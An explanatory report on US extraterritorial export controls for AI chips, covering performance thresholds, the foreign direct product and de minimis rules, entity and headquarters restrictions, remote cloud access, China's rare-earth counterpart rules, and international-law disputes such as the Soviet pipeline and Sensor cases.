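# Extraterritorial export controls, blocking statutes and allied controls on AI computing power

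## What are export controls, and how do they apply to AI computing power?

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to supply them for certain uses or to certain users. A state usually applies such a law at its own border. The United States also applies its controls to goods that have already left the country, to some goods that were never in it and, since November 2026, to chips in foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Such controls are extraterritorial, meaning that they govern conduct, goods or people outside the territory of the state that made them.

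Other governments have responded with blocking statutes, which forbid people under their jurisdiction to comply with specified foreign laws, or deny those laws legal effect. A company that does business in both places can therefore face conflicting legal requirements. Export controls are also less effective if a supplier in a third country can make the forbidden sale instead, so governments that impose them put considerable effort into persuading other governments to do the same.

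### Lists, licenses and review policies

Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, trace the modern American system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. The current statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover some military items and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The State Department licenses exports of most weapons under a separate law.

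The EAR contain a long control list, in which each entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. An exporter finds the entry that describes the product, then checks whether the reason for control applies to the destination country. If it does, the exporter needs a license unless a standing exception covers the sale.

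The exporter applies to BIS for a license, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it sends no recommendation, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disputes go up through interagency committees and can reach the president.

BIS publishes in advance how it will review each class of application, and this policy often matters more than the license requirement. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has no default. In January 2026, BIS kept the license requirement for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable or weaker chips, but moved them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the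 United States must test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

A criminal conviction for violating export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay that civil maximum, about $252 million. The payment settled allegations that it had reexported equipment without licenses after moving assembly and testing to South Korea.

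### Items, destinations, users and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any of these facts can trigger a license requirement, and AI chips are now subject to controls based on all four.

Controls based on items and destinations are easier to follow, because an exporter can mostly tell whether they apply from the product's data sheet and the shipping address. Entry 3A090 is one such control. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5, which lists countries under a US arms embargo, includes China.

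A control on users depends on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and accepted combined penalties of $140 million. Its customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the list, and BIS held that Cadence had reason to know this. A much broader user control applies to AI chips. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 an exporter has needed a license to send AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies even if the company receiving the chips is in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

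An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item, whatever the destination. It can cover products that are on no control list, such as an ordinary component on its way to a weapons program. This is the hardest type to comply with because the exporter has to judge the recipient's plans, which may change after delivery.

### Why AI chips became a target

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip controls in 2023, it argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks such chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), leaders in both Washington and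 Beijing regard semiconductors and AI as critical to future economic competitiveness as well as to security.

Unlike many other important goods, the best chips can be controlled because so few countries can make them. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, point out that the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the sole producers of advanced semiconductors and of many inputs needed to make them. These governments can therefore cut off supply, at least until China develops its own supply.

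The American controls have changed almost every year. BIS imposed the first set on China in October 2022. In October 2023 it changed the performance thresholds, covered more countries and added the headquarters test. In December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* (2024), BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The easing for the H200 followed in January 2026. Most recently, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS put its control on data centers abroad into force on November 19, 2026 and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

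### Measuring a chip

The entry for AI chips needs a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. That number is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, which normally gives the speed printed on the data sheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Doubling the bit length while halving the speed leaves the TPP unchanged.

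Take the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. NVIDIA lists its speed at 8 bits as 3,958 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of the university's computing cluster, explains the asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero. Without sparsity the speed is half as high. The American rule counts only dense operations, the kind with no skipping, so the calculation runs:

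3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits, the H100's dense speed is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, which again gives a TPP of 15,832. At 64 bits, its speed is 67 trillion and its TPP is 4,288. The rule uses the highest value, 15,832, which is more than three times the 4,800 at which entry 3A090 covers a data-center chip regardless of its size. Data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800 but at least 1,600 can also be covered if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough.

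TPP measures a chip's maximum arithmetic speed but not how fast it can fetch data from memory, which often slows real programs. The January 2026 rule therefore limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, is under both limits.

### Renting a chip instead of importing it

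A company can use an H100 chip without owning one by buying cloud compute, which is computing power in a data center that a customer rents and uses remotely. The customer uploads a program and data, the provider's chips run the program, and the customer downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. The customer would have got the same file by running the program on its own chips. The provider can raise the price or close the customer's account, but the chips never cross a border on the customer's behalf.

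Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, for example, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

Renting computing power remotely fits badly with a law about shipments. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports (shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country. When a Chinese company rents an hour on a chip in Malaysia, nobody ships or hands over anything. The chip may have needed a license to be shipped to Malaysia, but that was months earlier and the named recipient was the data center, which can take on new customers every week. American law does reach beyond physical goods in one respect. Fergusson and colleagues explain that an American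 company legally makes an export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. That rule does not obviously cover cloud rental, because the customer gets neither the chip nor the knowledge of how to make it.

In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, complained to Congress that existing controls were "physical" and that China could "access our tech through the cloud". The House has passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile used its existing powers. Its January 2026 rule makes applicants for H200 licenses name any remote users from China and seven other places, and requires the recipient of the chips to screen its customers. Its November 2026 rule treats service to Chinese-headquartered customers, above a set amount of computing power, as a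 controlled end use of the chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. Both rules still regulate the chips rather than the rental of computing time, so they apply to a data center only if it uses hardware that American law already covers.

### Acting alone or with others

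A control that one state adopts by itself is unilateral. The American entry for AI chips began as a unilateral control. Its official reason for control is "regional stability", a ground on which the United States controls items unilaterally, according to Fergusson and colleagues. The usual objection to unilateral controls is backfilling, in which suppliers in a country without the same control replace the lost sales. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the 2022 chip rule. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Since 1969, Congress has directed the government to consider whether a comparable good is available abroad before controlling it.

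States agree on multilateral controls within a broad standing regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and apply them through their own national laws. Plurilateral controls need only a smaller group of willing countries, without the consent of a wider regime. A small group can be enough where production is concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that the Dutch decision to block exports of these machines should in principle keep China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometer level. This approach is less suited to data centers, because many countries can host them.

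### Export controls and financial sanctions

Export controls and financial sanctions overlap, and news reports often conflate them. An export control covers an item and requires permission before that item moves or changes hands. Financial sanctions target a person, an organization or a country, and can forbid almost any dealing with it, including payments, loans and services that involve no goods. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers US sanctions, mostly under a statute that lets the president prohibit nearly all foreign economic transactions once an emergency is declared. A Chinese company can thus need a license to buy an H100 but still be free to hold dollars and buy American wheat. If the Treasury blocks the same company, it could also lose the use of its bank accounts and be unable to carry out its grain contracts.

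### One law forbids the sale, another forbids the refusal

Suppose a Chinese company orders H100 servers from the Shanghai sales subsidiary of a European server maker. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers the servers even though a European company built them, because American technology went into making the chips. The subsidiary needs a license to deliver them, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumes denial for reexports to China. If the Chinese government then orders everyone under its jurisdiction not to comply with the American rule, the subsidiary would break American law by delivering without a license and Chinese law by refusing to deliver because of that rule.

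Whether the refusal is lawful depends on the reason for it. The subsidiary could lawfully turn the order down because the customer does not pay its bills, or because the subsidiary has no stock. An investigator would have to find out why the company refused, and the company has a strong incentive to keep the true reason out of its letters.

The United States has long had a law of this second kind. The EAR's anti-boycott rules discourage, and in some cases prohibit, American companies from joining foreign boycotts that the US government does not support, including the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Companies must report any request to take part. BIS also enforces these rules, and Miller & Chevalier count three published settlements in the first half of 2026.

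## How can one country's export law bind companies in another?

American export law can bind a company abroad because of where its product came from, how the product was made, who works on the deal or who is buying. The company has to check each one, since a sale not covered by one rule can still fall under another.

### Reexports

An item made in the United States remains "subject to the EAR", meaning under the regulations' jurisdiction, wherever it goes and whoever owns it. Suppose a German distributor buys an American-made network switch and sells it to a customer in China. The shipment from Germany to China is a reexport. The distributor needs an American license if the EAR require one for sending that switch to that customer, even if German law allows the sale. The Applied Materials settlement concerned reexports of this kind.

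### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR when its share of controlled US content is small. Most complex products combine parts from many countries, so if one American component were enough to bring a European server under American law, the EAR would cover a large part of world trade in electronics. The usual limit for controlled content is 25% of the product's value, but it is 10% for a few destinations under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. "Controlled" content means American parts that would need a license if shipped to the same destination on their own, so the maker has to redo the calculation for each country.

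Take a foreign server worth $1,000,000 with $200,000 of American parts, and assume that the parts would need a license for every destination considered here:

$200,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 20%

The server is exempt at the 25% level, but at the 10% level the whole server needs a license, including the 80% of its value that is not American. The result also depends on the price. If the maker sells the same server for $750,000, the American share rises to 26.7%, which is over both limits.

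For some sensitive goods the EAR allow no exempt share at all. Many military items bound for Country Group D:5 are in this position.

The calculation works badly for chips. A processor from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, even though engineers designed its circuits with American software and the factory etched them with American machines, so a different rule covers such processors.

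### The foreign direct product rule

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software. The rule also covers a factory's output if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself such a direct product. The rule sets no minimum value, so a tool that contributes 1% of a chip's cost counts as much as one that contributes half.

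This is really a group of rules, ten of them in the BIS table of August 2024, and each combines a range of products with a range of destinations, users or uses. Four of them show how much they vary:

| Rule | Foreign-made products covered | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items that the US controls for national security reasons | The destination is a country of security concern, such as China, or an embargoed one, such as Iran |
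| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any product of specified American electronics, computer or telecommunications technology | A company with this footnote is a party to the deal, or the item will go into its products |
| Advanced computing | AI chips, computers that contain them and related items | The item is going to China or certain other countries, or to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau |
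| Supercomputer | Any product of specified American electronics, computer or telecommunications technology | The item is for a supercomputer in China or Macau |

An ordinary chip from a Taiwanese factory can go to most Chinese buyers without an American license, but it needs one if the company ordering it has a footnote 1 designation on the US Entity List. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, to make it harder for certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips.

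### A foreign chip, step by step

Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it. The chip performs 800 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 800 × 8 = 6,400. That is above the 4,800 threshold, so the chip falls within entry 3A090, one of the entries covered by the advanced-computing rule in paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

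The seller next checks how the chip was designed and made. The production test is met if the designers used American software from the specified entries. Even if they didn't, the test is met if any "major component" of the Taiwanese factory is a direct product of specified American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single etching machine is therefore enough, whether it is American or was built in Japan from American technology.

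The seller then considers where the chip is going. The rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" that the destination or buyer is covered. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the buyer is a laboratory in Beijing, the chip is subject to the EAR because China is in Country Group D:5. If the buyer is a German hospital ordering for its own use, the chip is outside this rule, even if it was made with American machines. If the buyer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, the chip is subject to the EAR because of where the parent is headquartered.

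The wording for that last case is unclear because BIS's table applies the headquarters test only to products that will incorporate the chip. A note in the regulation removes most of the doubt by applying the requirements whenever a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser or end user.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, so the seller has to check whether the sale requires one and whether any exception applies. The Beijing laboratory's chip needs a license, and BIS presumes denial.

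At 20% American content, the $1,000,000 server passes the ordinary de minimis test, but if it contains this AI chip and is going to Beijing, the foreign direct product rule can still bring it under American law.

A server maker may not know which machines its chip supplier uses, so BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* provides a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to particular destinations or users. Companies can pass the certificate down the supply chain. Using it is voluntary, and a company that holds one must still investigate warning signs.

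### Controls on what Americans may do

The EAR also restrict what "US persons" can do. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organized under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a US person under these rules. US persons need a license to support certain activities abroad, including weapons of mass destruction programs and foreign military intelligence, even if no American item is involved. Support includes arranging a shipment or performing a service.

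In October 2022 BIS applied the same approach to advanced chipmaking in China. An American engineer who works for a Chinese equipment maker may need a license to service its machines at an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the machines contain nothing American. A Chinese colleague can do the same job without a license. The following year BIS exempted many Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those with Chinese employers.

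### The Entity List and the companies its members own

Sellers in any country need a license to supply a company on the Entity List with items subject to the EAR. The list grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. A company can be added without breaking the law. BIS warned in May 2025 that it could list foreign parties for acting against American security interests "even where no export violation occurs", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. One example was training AI models on behalf of Chinese-headquartered parties when the models could support weapons of mass destruction.

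The list's traditional weakness is that it names particular legal entities. A listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name, and the seller may not need a license unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too.

BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. The rule extends the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed companies together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It would cover, for example, Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent is on the list.

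Take a chain of four companies, of which only Alpha is on the Entity List:

Alpha owns 60% of Beta → Beta owns 50% of Gamma → Gamma owns 40% of Delta

Beta is covered because Alpha owns more than half of it. Gamma is covered too, because once Beta is covered, its whole 50% stake in Gamma counts. The test does not multiply the stakes, which would give Alpha only 30% of Gamma (60% × 50%). Delta is not covered, because Gamma owns only 40% of it. If a second listed company bought 10% of Delta, the combined stake would reach 50% and Delta would be covered.

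To apply this rule, an exporter needs the ownership records of its customers, and of their owners, in countries where such records may not be public. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for one year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. During the suspension, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list is not subject to its parent's restrictions merely because of ownership.

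### Where the buyer's parent is headquartered

AI chips need a license if they are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, whether or not any company in the group is on the Entity List. The requirement therefore covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company.

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring traces the doubt to the AI Diffusion Rule, which, for the most powerful chips, had moved the requirement from the controls on end users into its own licensing scheme. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, which left the status of the older requirement unclear.

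Some Chinese AI companies bought chips such as Nvidia's GB200 through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. One unnamed source told the newspaper that the number of servers was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The evidence for that figure is thin, because it rests on a single source and the headline refers to chips while the article counts servers. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so the difference is large.

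In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said that the license requirement was still in force and that its policy of non-enforcement covered only sales to other companies. Shortly before, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that the non-enforcement policy required. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers both the chips and the computers and other controlled items that contain them. A license application has little chance of success because, under the January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) presumes denial for these buyers even when they are outside China.

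Tom's Hardware calls the earlier purchases legal, but BIS maintains that the license requirement never lapsed, which would make unlicensed sales violations unless an exception applied. Crowell & Moring advises companies assessing past sales to consider whether they can disclose them voluntarily, which can reduce a penalty.

The guidance was more lenient about chips already in place. "Bona fide" data center operators whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using or servicing them "until further notice". A separate provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids dealing in, using, storing or servicing an item with knowledge that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. Baker McKenzie reads the guidance as a partial exception to that prohibition, but points out that BIS has not defined "bona fide". The firm advises operators to reassess their obligations before they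 take on new customers or expand capacity.

### China's version

Nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued a rule with many of the same features. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), usually called Announcement No. 61, would require foreign companies to get a Chinese permit to ship certain goods between countries outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the notice as the ministry's first detailed account of how China's extraterritorial export controls would work.

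The goods are rare-earth magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films onto silicon. Foreign-made versions of these goods need a permit if controlled Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value. For a $1,000 magnet assembly, that threshold is $1, compared with $250 under the usual American limit.

Other parts of the notice resemble American law. One clause controls reexports of listed Chinese-origin items by a foreign company to a third country. Another depends on the technology used abroad to smelt rare earths or make magnets, much like the foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for buyers on its control lists and for subsidiaries at least 50% owned by such a buyer. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below and for AI research with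 potential military uses. Foreign sellers would also have to give the next recipient a declaration of the percentage of Chinese rare earths, whereas the comparable American certificate is optional.

The clause on Chinese-origin goods took effect at once, on October 9, 2025. The other two were due to follow on December 1, but on November 7 MOFCOM suspended the whole announcement until November 10, 2026, in its *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) (Announcement No. 70).

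On November 9, 2026 the ministry extended China's suspension until January 10, 2027, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. *China*, an entry in the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert, lists No. 61 among the postponed measures and gives January 11, 2027 as its new starting date. The suspension does not cover the narrower rare-earth licensing that China introduced in April 2025. American buyers were still reporting slow licenses under that system after the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Mariani.

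The American and Chinese suspensions end on the same date because the two governments negotiated them together. In *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Ma (2026) writes that the governments agreed in September to extend their wider trade arrangement until January 10. Either rule could therefore return if the talks fail.

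### Why companies abroad comply

BIS cannot send inspectors into a factory in Taiwan without permission, and other governments dispute whether some of its rules are lawful. Foreign companies mostly comply anyway because refusing would hurt them more than complying.

Fines are effective against a company with American assets, staff or customers. In 2023 BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate and its Singapore affiliate $300 million for selling drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The drives were foreign-made, and BIS brought the case under the foreign direct product rule.

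Cutting off a company's American supplies can hurt it more than a fine, and it works even if the company has little property in the United States. In April 2018 BIS barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken an earlier settlement, from receiving American items. Within weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the ban that summer after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

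ZTE could not replace its American chips and software in time. A company that can buy equivalents elsewhere is much less vulnerable. The foreign direct product rule is therefore strongest in chipmaking, where factories depend on equipment from a few companies, many of them American. China has comparable power over rare earths, and Mariani attributes the American decision to pause the Affiliates Rule to Chinese pressure over them.

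### Designing out American content

A company can also avoid these rules by removing whatever triggers them, though how hard this is depends on the rule. The maker of the $1,000,000 server could get down to the 10% limit by replacing $100,000 of American parts with foreign ones of the same value. To take a chip outside the foreign direct product rule, its maker would have to replace the specified American design software and every essential factory machine derived from specified American technology.

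Commercial satellites provide the most direct evidence of redesign. From 1999 the State Department controlled them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which have no de minimis exemption. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor developed satellites without ITAR-controlled parts and marketed them as "ITAR-free". A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. There is little doubt about the motive, because avoiding American controls was the selling point. But the ITAR were stricter than the rules for most civilian goods, so the incentive to redesign was unusually strong.

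Huawei similarly redesigned its phones after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019. Analysts at the bank UBS and the Japanese company Fomalhaut Techno Solutions took apart its new Mate 30 and found no American parts. But Huawei still depended on foreign factories that used American tools. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei in such factories, so the redesign no longer protected its supply. The Mate 30 is good evidence that a determined buyer can remove American components quickly, but it is only one product, and Huawei had exceptional engineering resources and no choice.

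Broader statistics are harder to interpret. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024), in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. Some of the untargeted customers may have redesigned their products to avoid American parts as a precaution, but the suppliers may equally have dropped them to be safe, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

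The evidence that companies replace American parts is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from a few prominent cases and does not show how common this is. It is a poor guide to AI chips because neither Thales nor Huawei's phone designers had to rebuild a chip production line without American technology.

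## Does international law allow this reach?

International law clearly allows a state to control what leaves its territory and what its own citizens do abroad. It is much less certain that a state may control a foreign company because the company's goods or technology originated in that state, and the American chip rules depend heavily on that claim.

No general treaty covers this question. The rules come from custom, which is what states regularly do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Governments' reactions to each other's claims are therefore evidence of what the law is.

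### The accepted grounds

Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, writes that a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, ask for a "substantial connection". Lawyers recognize several standard connections, and four of them matter for export controls:

- Territory: a state may regulate what happens inside its borders, including exports that leave from there.
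- Nationality: a state may regulate its citizens and companies wherever they are. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice looked mainly to a company's place of incorporation and registered office to decide its nationality.
- Effects: a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside its territory, such as an agreement between foreign companies to fix the prices its consumers pay.
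- Protection: a state may punish conduct abroad that threatens its security or basic government functions, such as counterfeiting its currency.

### Testing the American links

Dodge considers most of the October 2022 chip controls lawful, because territory justifies the controls on chips leaving the United States and nationality justifies the restrictions on American engineers. Dodge accepts the Entity List too, because it restricts exports from the United States, but the list also binds sellers in other countries.

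The foreign direct product rule is much harder to justify. When the South Korean company sells its AI chip to the Beijing laboratory, nobody involved is American or acts on American territory, and the sale has no immediate effect in the United States. The only connection is the American software or machines used to produce the chip. Dodge points out that the origin of technology is not a traditional ground of jurisdiction, and doubts that it is a genuine connection. The headquarters test does not help, because it connects the sale to China, not the United States.

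Reexports of American goods are harder to judge. Ruys and Ryngaert argue that if an American company ships goods to Iran through the Netherlands, the whole journey can count as an export from American territory. But if a Dutch company imports an American part and builds it into a machine, the machine is a Dutch product, and the United States has little claim over its sale unless the buyer gave an undertaking about its use. On this view, the de minimis rule excludes the weakest cases but doesn't solve the problem, because a German server with 30% American parts is still a German product.

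Legality also depends on the type of punishment. Foreign companies have no general right to buy American goods or use American banks, so Ruys and Ryngaert consider it lawful in principle to deny them access, even for conduct outside the United States. Fines and prison sentences, however, need a proper ground of jurisdiction. The 2018 ban on ZTE, at least where it stopped shipments from the United States, was therefore easier to defend than penalizing Seagate's Singapore affiliate for selling foreign-made drives. This distinction gives companies little protection in practice, as ZTE found when it lost its American supplies.

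### The Soviet pipeline dispute

European governments directly challenged these claims in 1982. The Soviet Union was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry natural gas to Western Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) reports that the Soviet Union was relying partly on European equipment and technology that originated in the United States.

After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan required a license for American oil and gas equipment bound for the pipeline. The Commerce Department was not issuing such licenses, so the requirement was effectively a ban, and it also covered reexports. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell 1984) gives the example of a European company that could not deliver a gas turbine because it contained rotors made by General Electric.

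In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment with no American parts. Foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled now needed permission to sell their own products for the Soviet pipeline. So did independent European companies that made equipment from American technical data, if they paid royalties to an American licensor or had agreed by contract to follow American export rules. The ban also applied to contracts already signed, so a manufacturer with half-built equipment would owe the Soviet Union damages if it obeyed. Cogswell attributes the extension partly to American frustration with the allies. The allies had signed a joint declaration on trade with the East at a summit that month, and President Mitterrand then denied that it would change French credit policy toward Moscow.

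Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, with Britain using its blocking law. Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, shipped compressors in August on the French government's orders. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) denied export privileges to companies in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain.

The European Community set out its legal case in August in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), which goes through the four grounds in turn. It argued that the regulated conduct took place in Europe, so the United States had no territorial jurisdiction over it. Subsidiaries incorporated in Europe were European companies regardless of who owned them, and a license from an American company did not make the licensee American. The United States also could not rely on the origin of the equipment,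 because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The Community cited court decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp holding that American jurisdiction does not follow American goods once they have been unloaded in another country.

The Community argued that the protective principle did not justify the ban because Reagan had issued it under the foreign policy section of the export statute, not the national security section. It argued that the effects doctrine did not apply because European sales to the Soviet Union would have no direct and substantial effect in the United States. It also cited the American anti-boycott rules, in which Congress had refused to let other governments recruit American companies for their foreign policy. The Europeans wanted the same protection for their own companies. Although the document argues one side's case, it is good evidence of customary law because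 it records what a group of major trading states believed the law to be.

### The geophone case

A Dutch court soon had to rule on the American order. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* summarizes the facts. A French company ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent. The delivery terms named the Soviet Union as the destination. Sensor agreed, then refused to deliver because of the American embargo. The buyer sued in The Hague.

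Dutch law governed the contract, so the American order could excuse Sensor only if the court chose to give it effect. The court asked first whether the order complied with international law. The report of *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992) lists nationality, protection and effects among the grounds it considered, and none of them worked:

1. Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries also determined a company's nationality by the law under which it was formed.
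2. Protection covers a state's security and similar vital interests, but the foreign policy aim of the embargo was not one of these.
3. The court could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

On September 17, 1982, the court ordered Sensor to deliver. A French court had reached a similar result in 1965, when the US Treasury pressed the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying China. The French court appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the sale, and the United States dropped the matter.

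*Sensor* is strong authority against regulating a foreign company because of who owns it, although it was an urgent ruling by a lower court. It is weaker authority on chips, because the geophones were not of American origin and the court did not need to decide whether the United States keeps jurisdiction over American goods abroad. The modern rules also avoid basing jurisdiction over a foreign company on its American ownership, since a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a "US person" under the EAR.

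### How the dispute ended

When Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on November 13, 1982, he announced that the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic goods and to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives. France denied being party to any such deal. Cogswell notes that lifting the sanctions ended the dispute before the courts could settle the legal question.

The United States did not give up the legal claim, and it had a good case under American law. A 1983 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, concludes that Congress clearly meant the controls to cover foreign subsidiaries and American goods and technology abroad. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to use foreign policy controls to break existing contracts, but left the controls' reach abroad in place. Ruys and Ryngaert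 find that the later sanctions on Iran also included reexport controls.

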